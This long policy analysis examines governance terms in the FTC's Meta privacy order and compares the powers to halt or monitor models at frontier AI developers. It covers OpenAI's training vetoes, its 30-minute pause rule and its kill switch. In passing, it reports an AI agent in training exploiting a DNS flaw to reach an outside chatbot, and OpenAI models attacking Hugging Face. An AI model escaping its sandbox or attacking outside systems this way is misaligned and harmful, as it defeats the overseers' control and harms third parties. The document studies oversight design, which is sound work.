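New York's cybersecurity rule for banks, insurers and other financial companies makes it easier for executives to admit a failure. By 15 April each year, the highest-ranking executive and the chief information security officer must sign either a certification that the company materially complied during the previous year or an acknowledgment that it did not. If they sign the acknowledgment, they must identify each requirement the company missed and give a timetable for meeting it. The company must keep the records supporting either form for five years.

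Facebook has no such alternative. If it discloses a problem to the FTC, its executives can truthfully make the statement about awareness, but they must still certify that the company complied in all material respects. Part XI doesn't specify what happens if they can't honestly sign. A second form would be easy to add, and the FTC could promise to treat a prompt admission more leniently than a failure it discovers itself.

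| | Facebook order | Sarbanes-Oxley | New York cybersecurity rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs | Chief executive and compliance officers | Chief executive and chief financial officer | Highest-ranking executive and chief information security officer |
| Duty to check before signing | None beyond the listed sources | Evaluate the company's controls | Base the answer on adequate records |
| Separate form for admitting noncompliance | No | No | Yes |
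| Criminal penalty specific to certification | No | Yes | No |

New York's rule is weaker on personal liability. In 2022 the state's financial regulator found that EyeMed, a vision insurance company, had wrongly certified compliance for four years. EyeMed paid $4.5 million, but the regulator did not penalize the executives who had signed the certifications.

### An order that follows the chief executive

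The FTC took a tougher approach to James Cory Rellas, the chief executive of Drizly, an alcohol delivery service. Hackers stole data on about 2.5 million Drizly customers in 2020 after breaking into the account of an executive who had reused a password. The FTC alleged that Rellas had hired senior managers for other departments but nobody to take charge of security. Its final order of January 2023 binds both Drizly and Rellas.

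For ten years, Rellas must ensure that any business he joins has an information security programme if it holds data on at least 25,000 people. This applies if he is the majority owner, the chief executive or a senior officer responsible for security. Uber, which had bought Drizly, closed the service in 2024. An order against the company alone would then have had almost no effect, but Rellas's obligations continue until 2033.

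Christine Wilson, who had voted for the Facebook settlement, supported the case against Drizly but opposed naming Rellas. She thought the FTC was substituting its judgement for the company's about where a chief executive should focus. Her objection has some force where an executive made a reasonable choice among competing risks, but less where he had already received a clear warning, and the FTC alleged that Drizly had an earlier security failure in 2018.

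The Drizly order makes Rellas responsible for building a programme, so if he doesn't, the FTC can act without proving what he knew when he signed a form. A drafter could use the same approach for certifications by making the chief executive a party to the order, with a personal duty to inquire before signing. The executive would then have to consent personally as well as for the company, and the Facebook board's position in 2019 suggests that some companies would pay a great deal to avoid that.

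## What changed at Meta under the order

The FTC's commissioners split over the Facebook settlement in July 2019, partly over how much it would change the company. The majority predicted that Mark Zuckerberg would no longer make privacy decisions alone, because the compliance officers and the Independent Privacy Committee would share responsibility for them. The dissenters expected much less change. Rohit Chopra wrote that the settlement did not change the structure and financial incentives behind the violations. In his view, Facebook could still decide how much data to collect, as long as it created a paper trail.

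Both sides could be right, because the majority never claimed that the order would change how Facebook made money. The majority said Congress should decide how far companies may collect and profit from data, since the FTC Act gave the agency no "free rein" to decide this itself. Meta (2024) later quoted this passage against the FTC.

The dissenters' prediction about the business model can be checked against the company's annual reports. Advertising revenue grew from about $70 billion in 2019 to $161 billion in 2024, while its share of total revenue went from 98.5% to 97.6%. The majority's prediction is much harder to check because it concerns who wins arguments inside Meta. Nobody has publicly reported a case in which the committee or a compliance officer stopped something Zuckerberg wanted. That could mean nobody tried, or that managers dropped ideas early because they expected an objection.

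### The assessor's first report

Facebook had until 24 October 2020 to put its new privacy programme in place. It chose the consulting firm Protiviti as its assessor, and the FTC's staff and the Justice Department approved the choice. Protiviti examined the programme's first six months, and Facebook sent the report to the FTC on 1 July 2021.

The public knows about the report mainly through the FTC's *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order*, issued in May 2023. In it, the FTC explained why it wanted to change the existing order and gave Meta a chance to answer. Protiviti found that the "key foundational elements" of an effective programme were in place, but some were much more mature and complete than others. It concluded that the gaps required "substantial additional work" and more investment.

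The faults affected most of the programme, including risk assessments, privacy reviews, data deletion and staff training. The FTC was particularly concerned about Facebook's oversight of outside developers, where earlier failures had led to the Cambridge Analytica affair. But the public version blacks out the number of faults and nearly every description of them. It shows that the privacy reviews had faults, but not whether the reviewers missed deadlines, kept poor records or approved products they should have rejected.

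Such a critical report is itself some evidence of change. PwC, the accounting firm that assessed Facebook under the 2012 order, told the FTC in 2017 that the company's privacy controls were working effectively, although its review covered a period when Facebook already knew about Cambridge Analytica. The 2020 order requires the assessor to look for gaps and forbids it to rely mainly on what managers say, and Protiviti found many gaps within six months. This is probably the clearest improvement the order has produced, though it gave the FTC better information without necessarily improving Facebook's conduct.

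The FTC then took 22 months to act on the report. A drafter could give the regulator a deadline for responding to an assessment, so that the company knows which faults it must fix first.

The agency also accused Meta of two deceptions. Facebook had promised in 2018 that an app would stop receiving a user's private data once the user had not opened it for 90 days, but some apps kept receiving data until June 2020. Facebook had also told parents that children could talk only to approved contacts on Messenger Kids, a messaging app for children under 13, but coding errors let some children join group chats and video calls with unapproved contacts.

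Both problems ended too early to test the governance terms. Facebook fixed the last Messenger Kids error in early July 2019, before the FTC announced the settlement. The data sharing ended about four months before the new privacy programme had to be running. Meta says it found both problems itself, fixed them quickly and told the FTC.

### Meta's answer

Meta's main reply was that the FTC had judged a twenty-year programme by its first six months. Protiviti had called the programme "appropriately comprehensive" and had never concluded that the company failed to set it up.

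Meta also argued that most of the gaps did not breach the order, because Protiviti had measured the programme against broader professional standards. For example, the order requires privacy training for employees, but Meta had chosen to train interns and contingent workers too. The FTC had also criticized Meta's monitoring of some higher-risk developers. Meta replied that the order gave it until October 2021 to carry out those checks, six months after Protiviti's review period ended.

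Two experts wrote reports supporting Meta. Eugene Soltes, a professor at Harvard Business School, argued that the number of gaps is a poor measure of a compliance programme, because a company that keeps looking for faults will keep finding them. Larry Thompson, a former deputy attorney general who had monitored Volkswagen's compliance, thought Protiviti's findings were to be expected at a company of Meta's size and would have been more worried by a report with no gaps.

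They are right about the count, but the FTC had also relied on how serious the worst gaps were, which outsiders cannot judge because of the redactions. Meta's claim that the FTC had identified no harm to users is even weaker, because a privacy programme is supposed to reduce risks before anyone gets hurt, and people whose data leaks often never find out.

Meta's best evidence is the second assessment, which it sent to the FTC on 30 June 2023. Protiviti found no gaps in the vast majority of the programme's safeguards and said Meta had effectively addressed earlier weaknesses. Meta complained that the FTC had issued its order to show cause only hours before its staff were due to hear a preview of these findings. The complaint is fair because the agency had already waited almost two years and could have heard the findings first.

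Meta says that by April 2024 Protiviti had confirmed that the company had fixed every problem from the first report. Some fixes therefore took more than two years. Meta seems to have improved its programme because of the assessor's reports, but outsiders can't tell from them whether the programme changed what Meta launched.

### The proposed ban on new products

The FTC's *Proposed Decision and Order*, issued with the order to show cause, would have replaced the 2020 terms. Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, one of the two dissenters in 2019, was among the three commissioners who supported it. The proposal's two biggest changes addressed the weaknesses the dissenters had seen.

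One change would have affected Meta's business model by limiting its use of data from people under 18 to purposes such as running its services, keeping them secure and obeying the law. The change would have barred Meta from using the data to target advertising or improve its algorithms. When users turned 18, Meta would have had to delete the data it had collected from them as minors unless they agreed within six months to let it keep the data. Alvaro Bedoya, another of the three commissioners, doubted whether the alleged violations were closely enough related to the restrictions on using minors' data.

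The other change would have added a power to halt product launches, which the original order lacks. Part X of the proposal would have barred Meta from introducing any new or modified product, service or feature unless the latest assessment showed a fully compliant programme with no material gaps. If the assessment found a material gap, the ban would have lasted until the assessor confirmed to the FTC in writing that Meta had completely fixed it.

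If the assessor found a material gap in how Meta deletes data from closed accounts, Meta could not launch a new camera effect on Instagram, change its tools for advertisers or sell a new headset until the assessor had written to the FTC. It could still repair security flaws and fix code to keep existing features working. It could also release a product designed solely to protect users' data if it gave the FTC 30 days' notice and the assessor approved in writing.

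Zuckerberg could not have lifted this ban. That power would have belonged to an outside firm that Meta selected with the FTC's approval. The committee and the compliance officers would still have been unable to stop a product.

The ban was also much too broad. A single gap would have stopped every launch, including those of unrelated products. Meta would therefore have pressed the assessor to call each gap immaterial, and the proposal did not define "material". An assessor who knew that finding a material gap could stop all launches at a company of Meta's size might also search less thoroughly for faults. The first report was useful because Protiviti could criticize the programme without stopping Meta's launches.

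The ban could also have missed a serious failure, because it depended on the most recent assessment and the assessor produces one only every two years. If Meta had dismantled its programme a month after a clean report, it could have kept launching products for nearly two more years without triggering the ban. A dangerous product could also have launched under a programme that passed its assessment, because the assessor would have judged the programme and not the product. A halt limited to the products affected by a gap in the programme would cost less and be easier to use.

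Meta counted more than 800 changes in the FTC's proposal, but the proposal would have left some of the order's main weaknesses in place. It didn't specify who decides the outcome of a privacy review, and the committee still would not have received the quarterly report on those reviews.

The FTC also made mistakes when it renumbered the order. The privacy programme moved to Part VIII, but parts of the certification clause referred to Part IX, which covers the assessor. Under a literal reading, the chief executive would have relied on internal statements about the wrong part of the order.

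None of these changes had taken effect by early December 2026, because Meta and the FTC are still arguing over who can modify the order. In the FTC's January 2025 *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority*, the commissioners held that the agency can modify consent orders, but they did not decide whether the facts justified this modification. The appeals court sent the dispute back to Judge Kelly on 16 May 2025, and Meta has again asked him for an injunction, according to MediaPost's *Meta Renews Battle With FTC Over Teen Data*. The government replied, MLex reported in April 2026, that Meta had settled under a law that lets the agency modify its own orders, subject to later review by an appeals court.

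### Spending and staff

Meta said its investment in its privacy programme since 2019 would reach $5 billion by the end of 2023, according to MediaPost's *Judge Sides With FTC In Fight With Meta Over Teens' Data*. That is the same amount as the penalty it paid in 2020, and about 1% of its revenue over those five years. By early 2025 Meta put the total at more than $8 billion. It also told the FTC that it had built a new organization, hired hundreds of people and had thousands of professionals working on the programme full time.

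These figures make it hard to argue that Meta ignored the order. But the total doesn't separate work the order required from work Meta would have done anyway, such as replacing old databases or complying with European law. It also doesn't show how much influence the new staff had, since a company can hire many privacy reviewers and still let product managers overrule them.

### Automated reviews

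In May 2025, NPR reported from internal documents that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its reviews of privacy and other product risks. Previously, human reviewers had to approve a change before it went out. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an immediate decision, with a list of risks and conditions. The team confirms that it has met the conditions before launch. People would still review some projects, such as those that raised new kinds of risk, but not by default.

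Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that human experts still handled new and complex issues, and that it audited the automated decisions. The documents suggested it was also considering automation in more sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

There is a good case for automating some of this work. The order requires a review of every new or modified product, however small, and a person who checks hundreds of trivial changes may have little time left for a dangerous one. At a thousand reviews a month, automating 90% would leave about a hundred for people to examine properly.

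The main danger is that the product team's own answers determine whether anyone else looks at the project. Elon Musk's settlement with the SEC had a similar weakness, because Musk judged which of his tweets might need a lawyer's approval. An engineer who doesn't see a privacy problem will describe the product as low-risk, and the software may be unable to detect the mistake. Audits would help if they covered the products as well as the questionnaires.

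Automation probably doesn't breach the order by itself, since the order doesn't clearly require a person to do the review. Products for minors are a harder case because they need a Privacy Review Statement. If software wrote that statement from a product team's answers, it could easily omit a safer alternative that the team had discussed but not entered.

### Cuts to the risk team

In October 2025, Meta cut jobs in the organization that reviewed its products for privacy and other risks. The New York Times put the number at more than 100. Business Insider reported that Michel Protti, the company's senior privacy officer for products, told staff that automation meant Meta no longer needed as many people in some roles. Meta said the changes reflected the maturity of its programme and that it would maintain high compliance standards.

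The order protects Protti's post but not his staff, so it would have given him no way to block the cuts if he had objected. There is no public evidence that he did, and he may well have thought the smaller team was sufficient.

Whether the cuts did any harm depends on what the software missed. If the number of serious incidents stayed flat while reviews became faster, Meta would have been right to call the old process wasteful. Meta reports the larger incidents involving outside developers to the FTC, but neither Meta nor the FTC publishes a regular count.

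### The WhatsApp security lawsuit

Attaullah Baig, a former head of security at WhatsApp, sued its owner, Meta, in September 2025. He alleged that about 1,500 WhatsApp engineers had unrestricted access to users' data and could copy it without leaving a record. He said he had warned senior executives and had written to Zuckerberg in January 2024. He also said that Meta had retaliated against him and then dismissed him in February 2025.

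Meta denied the claims. It said it had fired Baig for poor performance and that he had misrepresented the work of its security teams. It also pointed out that the federal workplace safety agency, which handles some whistleblower complaints, had dismissed his retaliation complaint.

If Baig is right about the engineers, the failure would be serious, because the order requires Meta to limit access to tables of users' data to employees with a business need. The alleged gap would have persisted through several years of assessments, quarterly committee meetings and certifications. A warning would also have reached the chief executive, who would have had personal knowledge of it when he signed the next certification.

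Baig's account is the allegation of a dismissed employee with a financial stake in the case, but much of it is easy to check. Meta's access records should show how many engineers had permission to open each table in January 2024, and the FTC can demand those records. The assessor's working papers should show whether anyone tested those permissions.

### Evidence that could show an effect

The best evidence on whether the order changed decisions would be how often managers changed products after reviewers objected to them. If reviewers objected to 200 products in a year, the reviews mattered a great deal if managers changed 150 of them, but reviewers had little authority if managers overruled them 190 times. The number of rejections alone would be harder to interpret, because a low figure could mean either that reviewers approve everything or that teams abandon bad ideas before submitting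 them.

| Evidence | Who has it | Is it public? |
|---|---|---|
| Products rejected or approved with conditions | Meta and the assessor; the FTC on request | No |
| Safer designs that Meta considered but did not use | Meta and the assessor; the FTC on request | No |
| Objections that managers overruled | Possibly nobody, since the order doesn't require a separate record | No |
| Requests the committee made and managers' responses | Meta, if the minutes record them | No |
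| Time taken to fix the assessor's findings | Meta, the assessor and the FTC | Only in outline |

The 2023 proposal would have made some of this record public by requiring Meta to post versions of its certifications and incident reports on its website. Meta would also have had to keep a list of product changes, with its reasons for reviewing or not reviewing each one, but the proposal would not have required Meta to publish it. A drafter could go further by requiring a yearly public count of rejections, conditions and overruled objections, which would reveal almost nothing about unreleased products.

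Even with those figures, it would be hard to tell how much the order itself had achieved. Europe's main privacy law took effect in 2018 and California's in 2020. In 2021 Apple began requiring apps to ask iPhone users for permission before tracking them across other companies' apps and websites. Meta expected this to reduce its 2022 revenue by about $10 billion. Apple's change probably did more to limit the data behind Meta's advertising than any governance term in the order.

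In November 2021 Meta announced that it would shut down Facebook's facial recognition system and delete the face data of more than a billion people. An outsider cannot tell whether the privacy committee played any part in this decision. The FTC's order restricted the technology, but Facebook had also just paid $650 million to settle a lawsuit under an Illinois law on biometric data, and Meta itself cited public concern and unclear regulation.

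Recent cases against Meta don't settle the matter either. *Meta on the spot for $25 billion under New Mexico privacy ruling* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the New Mexico jury that found 43 million violations in September 2026 was considering the Cambridge Analytica affair. That affair mostly concerns how the company behaved before the order. Meta's settlement with the states over young users will make later comparisons harder. *Meta pledges to overhaul kids’ safety protections, pay $17 billion* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the settlement requires limits on teenagers' use of the apps, including a two-hour daily cap. If Meta now collects less data from teenagers, the reason may be that they spend less time on its apps.

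The effect of Meta's independent committee is hard to measure. Twitter's 2022 order required similar privacy reviews without such a committee, but Twitter changed owners and lost half its staff within months, which would obscure any difference the committee made. Comparing Meta with its own past is also difficult, because Facebook did not have to record its review decisions in the same way before Meta's order. An apparent rise in rejections could just reflect better record-keeping.

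The most useful comparison may be between Meta's human reviews and its automated ones. The FTC can ask for the quarterly reports from before and after the 2025 change and compare how often each process rejected a product or attached conditions. It could then ask experienced reviewers to re-examine a random sample of the automated approvals without telling them what the software had decided. If they would have stopped or changed many of those products, Meta's human reviewers had been catching problems that the software missed.

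## Who can stop a model at a frontier AI developer

The Facebook order did not expressly give anyone the power to stop a product. Before seeking a clause that grants this power at a frontier AI developer, a lawyer needs to know who already has it. A clause that gives a safety team a right it already has wastes the enforcer's leverage, and one that conflicts with the company's own rules could lead to a dispute over which applies.

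A developer decides whether to train a model, how to test it and whether its own staff may use it, as well as whether to release it to customers. A model can do harm at any of these stages, though most public debate concerns release. Researchers sometimes run a model on a much larger scale than customers do. OpenAI set 10,000 AI agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. Once OpenAI's staff start using a model in their daily work, it can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code.

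In July 2026 OpenAI restored limited staff access to a model designed for long tasks, after suspending its use over safety failures. Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* that monitoring of staff use had revealed behaviour the company's earlier tests missed. A settlement that covered only releases would not have applied to this internal use.

### OpenAI's leaders decide on release

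OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* divides authority over the most serious risks among three bodies. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), part of the nonprofit's board, oversees those decisions and has further powers under OpenAI's agreements with two states.

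The advisory group therefore has the right to object to a release but cannot stop it. If the group recommended another month of tests, the leadership could reject the recommendation, and only the SSC could then stop the release.

Under its framework, OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. The framework requires safeguards during development only for models that reach the "Critical" threshold, including those the company never plans to release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September 2026 that Astra was the first model to reach the Critical threshold, because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

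OpenAI had slowed down before making that announcement. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training and says the largest planned run was still on hold. The company restarted that run at the end of August. But according to Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, the framework had never set out which safeguards a Critical model needed, so the company was improvising them. The pause seems to have been a serious and expensive precaution, but without a written standard, the people who wanted to resume training could also decide when it was safe. A settlement should set the conditions for resuming training before a pause is needed.

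### Two frameworks with different legal consequences

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with California's SB 53 and European rules. It mainly covers models released outside the company, and covers internal use only "in some cases", where a model might get around human oversight. The older framework applies to internal use more generally.

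The difference matters because SB 53's penalties apply to the newer document. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the older one. The newer document drops the commitment to stop further development when a model reaches the Critical threshold, and no longer makes the Safety Advisory Group responsible for judging whether safeguards are sufficient.

The document is also vague about who decides. If the remaining risk is acceptable, a model "may be approved for continued development and internal use", but the sentence doesn't specify who approves it. For more detail on deployment decisions, the document refers readers to an appendix of the older framework. California's attorney general could argue that this makes the appendix part of the framework that SB 53 enforces. OpenAI would reply that citing the appendix doesn't commit the company to following it. A settlement could avoid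 the dispute by attaching the decision rules as an exhibit and requiring the company to follow them.

### A review before staff can use a model

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, deals with internal use more directly. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Before moving to the next stage, a model must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards, according to 日本時事新聞. Before staff can use a model in their ordinary work, OpenAI tests whether it tries to bypass security restrictions and how easily monitors can detect misbehaviour. OpenAI then monitors all internal use of its frontier models.

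This is a clear improvement on a rule that covers only release. However, the Safety Advisory Group "may" examine the decision at each stage, so a model could apparently move into staff use without the group's review. Changing "may" to "must" would guarantee the group a chance to object, but giving it the power to keep the model in research would require a separate sentence.

The advisory group has the final say only on whether to disclose a safety incident to the public. Any OpenAI employee can propose disclosure, and when people disagree, the group decides. OpenAI is evidently willing to give the group a binding vote, although this one doesn't cover the model itself.

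### A veto over training runs

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes stronger rules for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it gets. It argues that a developer should have structured safety documentation before continuing any such training run on a frontier model. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power.

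*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜) describes OpenAI's procedure for approving a training run. After the training team has written its case, someone from another team writes a dissent report, looking for holes in the argument and separately assessing the risk. The training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of research or a research vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run.

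This would give the head of safety the power to halt a training run, whereas the advisory group cannot halt a release. The result is slightly odd, because a safety official could stop the training of a model that might be dangerous but could not block its release once it was finished.

OpenAI called its recommendations "initial guidelines" and described safety cases as an "aspirational north star". 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reports that each reviewer "should" have a veto and that the company is still putting the recommendations into practice. A company that departs from an aspiration has not clearly broken a promise, so an enforcer would struggle to base a case on that departure.

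The veto's value also depends on who is head of safety. A chief executive who disliked one head of safety's vetoes could appoint another who used them less. The guidelines would hold senior research leaders accountable for the safety case in their performance reviews, which would give them a reason to take it seriously. But whoever writes those reviews can also mark someone down for delaying a valuable run.

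Even with these weaknesses, the guidelines are useful to an enforcer because OpenAI could hardly argue that a training veto is unworkable after recommending one. The enforcer could propose the same procedure as a binding term and add protection for the head of safety and whoever writes the dissent report.

### Stopping a job that is already running

A veto before training starts does not help if a model begins to misbehave halfway through. Under the rules OpenAI announced in August, a monitoring system alerts the safety, security and research teams to a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If the teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are "expected to pause the activity".

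The company has also built a central switch. OpenAI's *Control Room* says the system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job, and that it stops the output if Control Room fails. The switch works on the servers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into a particular program.

An incident on 20 September suggests that deciding to stop a model can take far longer than stopping it. An agent in training exploited a fault in DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and that a person began to investigate three minutes later. Staff stopped the job two and a half hours after that, and a faster switch would have saved almost none of that time. If the 30-minute rule covered this alert, staff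 took about five times as long as it allowed.

The August rule also gives nobody a casting vote if the safety team thinks an alert is genuine and the research team is sure it is false. The rule is written as if the teams will agree. It would be simple to require a pause unless the head of safety agrees that the alert is false.

Automatic stops avoid some of these arguments. OpenAI's monitoring now stops a research job if it detects that a model has reached the internet. The September guidelines would also pause a run if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. But someone could acknowledge the alert with a click and let the job continue. A better rule would keep the job stopped until a named person had recorded why it was safe to resume.

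If false alarms stopped a job ten times a day, researchers would understandably ask for a higher threshold, which would make the monitor less sensitive. A settlement should therefore specify who can change the threshold. Otherwise, the research team could undo the company's concession by raising it.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy created a Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the 2025 version, the officer and the chief executive together decided whether a model's safeguards were sufficient, then informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The policy therefore gave the trust no direct power to stop a model. But the trust's members, who have no financial stake in the company, elect some of its directors, and those directors could help replace a chief executive who ignored serious warnings. That would take much longer than an ordinary release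 decision.

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework gives internal councils, whose members work for the company, the power to halt a model. If a model reaches one of the framework's danger thresholds, the appropriate council must find the safety case adequate before general release. In September 2025 the company extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

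Under Meta's 2025 framework, reviewers assess the remaining risk, and a leadership team decides whether to approve the release, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. The company's privacy reviews are similar in that specialists give advice, but the Facebook order doesn't specify who decides.

The table compares the authority these published rules give to the people who assess danger. What happens in practice may differ.

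| | Access to information | Right to object | Power to halt | Protection from dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Safety Advisory Group | Yes, but may not see every decision | Yes, by recommendation | No | None known |
| OpenAI: head of safety | Yes | Yes | Over training runs, under guidelines not yet fully in place | None known |
| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Officer | Yes | Yes | Shared with the chief executive | None known |
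| Google DeepMind: internal councils | Yes | Yes | Over release and some internal use | None known |
| Meta: risk reviewers | Yes | Yes, by advice | No | None known |

The last column is the weakest. A removal rule like the one for Facebook's compliance officers would add something at all four companies.

### How the published rules compare with other industries

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave reasons for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%.

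Governance covers who makes decisions and who checks them. The median company scored 20% on it, while a company that matched the best of the twelve companies on each criterion would score 75%. The gap was larger for governance than for any other part of the frameworks. That gap helps an enforcer, who can often ask a company for something that a competitor has already promised.

Anthropic scored 75% for documenting a senior executive responsible for risk. Cohere, G42 and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning a related role, and the median was zero. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

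The study found that most companies reserve the right to decide later on important steps such as pausing development. They use phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate", and often leave it unclear who makes the final decision or can veto it. Several judge their own risks partly against what competitors are doing, so one company's careless release could give another a reason to lower its standards. To avoid this, a settlement should tie the power to halt a model to that model's own test results.

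These scores are based on published documents, so they don't show whether a company follows its framework or has strong internal rules that it hasn't published. The researchers acknowledge that the scores involve judgement and that they looked for the presence of commitments, not their quality. Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the study, also helped write the proposal on which the criteria are based, so the benchmark partly reflects the group's own view of good practice. The study came out in December 2025, before OpenAI's new rules.

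Even so, the finding about missing decision rights is fairly convincing because anyone can check the wording. The researchers also found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without clearly explaining why. A settlement that requires a company to "follow its framework" might therefore become weaker each year. The settlement should attach a dated copy of the framework and forbid the company from replacing it with a weaker one without the regulator's consent.

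### The case for internal audit

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) argues for an internal team that checks whether the company's risk management works and reports directly to the board, so that the board doesn't have to rely on managers.

His proposal uses the Three Lines Model, a common division of work. At an AI developer, the first line would be the researchers who train a model and are responsible for managing its risks. The second would be the safety specialists who advise and challenge them. The third would be internal auditors, who would check, for example, whether the safety specialists saw every model they were supposed to see. The auditors would not decide whether a particular model is safe.

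OpenAI's 30-minute rule would suit this kind of audit. An auditor could compare the time of each high-priority alert from the past quarter with the time staff paused or cleared the job. If staff missed the deadline in 40 cases out of 50, the board would learn that they usually didn't follow the rule. The safety team might not want to report this itself, since it may have caused some of the delays.

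Schuett thinks internal audit would also give employees somewhere to take concerns. He cites studies that link internal audit with stronger internal controls and better fraud prevention, though well-run companies may simply be more likely to have good auditors. He also admits that audit creates friction, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that the benefits depend on whether individual auditors can recognize a bad practice. This last limit is serious in AI, where an experienced bank auditor may not know what an adequate test of a model looks like.

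Internal audit would mainly improve the board's access to information. It would not give anyone the power to stop a model. The auditors would also need protection, so a settlement could let a committee of independent directors appoint the head of audit and set that person's pay, as it could for a compliance officer.

### Safety staff who resigned or lost their jobs

OpenAI lost several senior safety staff in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) names Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems; Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics; Joshua Achiam, the former head of mission alignment; and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. Heidecke announced his departure days before the company's models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. These departures alone do not prove that OpenAI ignored anyone's advice.

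Resignations can still influence a company that needs scarce specialists. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort with its August pause and would have lost even more researchers without it. But an employee can apply this pressure only once, and the company then has one fewer internal critic.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that month. Speaking for himself and not the company, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but considered current models low-risk. Safety staff can disagree, as these two did, so a clause that gives "the safety team" a veto has to specify how the team decides.

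In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers. The three, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's oversight bodies, that people could now be fired suddenly for conduct considered normal a month earlier, and that their former colleagues were afraid to speak. Jasmine Wang had co-led the programme on safety cases, which OpenAI wants its leaders to review before training. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an independent evaluator, in its investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

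The letter gives the dismissed employees' side. A company may have good reasons to fire someone who works on safety, and an outsider can't tell from the letter whether OpenAI did. That is a good argument for having an independent person review the reasons before such a dismissal takes effect.

The Facebook order protects only designated compliance officers, so it would probably not have covered any of the three. At an AI developer, junior researchers may know more about a dangerous model than the head of safety. A settlement could require independent directors to approve the dismissal of anyone who had written a dissent report or reported a serious safety concern in the previous year. This rule would need an exception for urgent misconduct, such as stealing a model, and the directors would review those dismissals within a few days.

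### The White House Accord

The newest promises about safety teams come from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed with President Trump in September 2026. According to a December Reuters report, the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

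Requiring a company to form a safety team does not by itself give the team any decision rights. A company that already employs safety researchers could meet the deadline by moving them into one department and renaming it. The auditors can report that a safety team exists without asking whether anyone listens to it. They will also start work a month before the standards are due, so they may have little to audit against at first.

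The commitments are voluntary, so the government probably could not sue a company simply for breaking them. It might have a deception case if a company publicly claimed to have an independent safety team and the team was neither independent nor consulted. The standards due in January could still add decision rights. An enforcer negotiating a settlement before then should put the team's powers in the settlement, where a court can enforce them.

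## The safety committee terms in OpenAI's agreements with two states

In October 2025 OpenAI promised the attorneys general of California and Delaware that a committee of its nonprofit's board could stop the release of a model. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) already existed, but the states got OpenAI to put the committee's authority in writing in exchange for not opposing a corporate restructuring. These agreements are the closest existing example of a governance term on safety at a frontier AI developer. They give the SSC much stronger powers than Facebook's privacy committee has, but the states have weaker means of enforcing the agreements than the FTC has with Facebook.

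### Why OpenAI needed two attorneys general to stand aside

OpenAI started in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. In 2019 the nonprofit launched a commercial subsidiary, which it controlled, to pay for the work. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) describes the plan OpenAI announced in December 2024. The subsidiary would become a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a stated public purpose, and would run the business on its own. The nonprofit would fund health care, education and science.

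State attorneys general act for the people a charity exists to help, because a charity has no shareholders who could sue if its directors gave away something valuable. For OpenAI, those people are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charities that do business or hold assets in the state, including those from other states.

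Either state could have sued to block the restructuring. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, even a weak lawsuit might have caused a long delay, and OpenAI wanted the new structure to raise more money and perhaps go public. In May 2025 OpenAI gave up its plan to end the nonprofit's control, then spent months negotiating the details.

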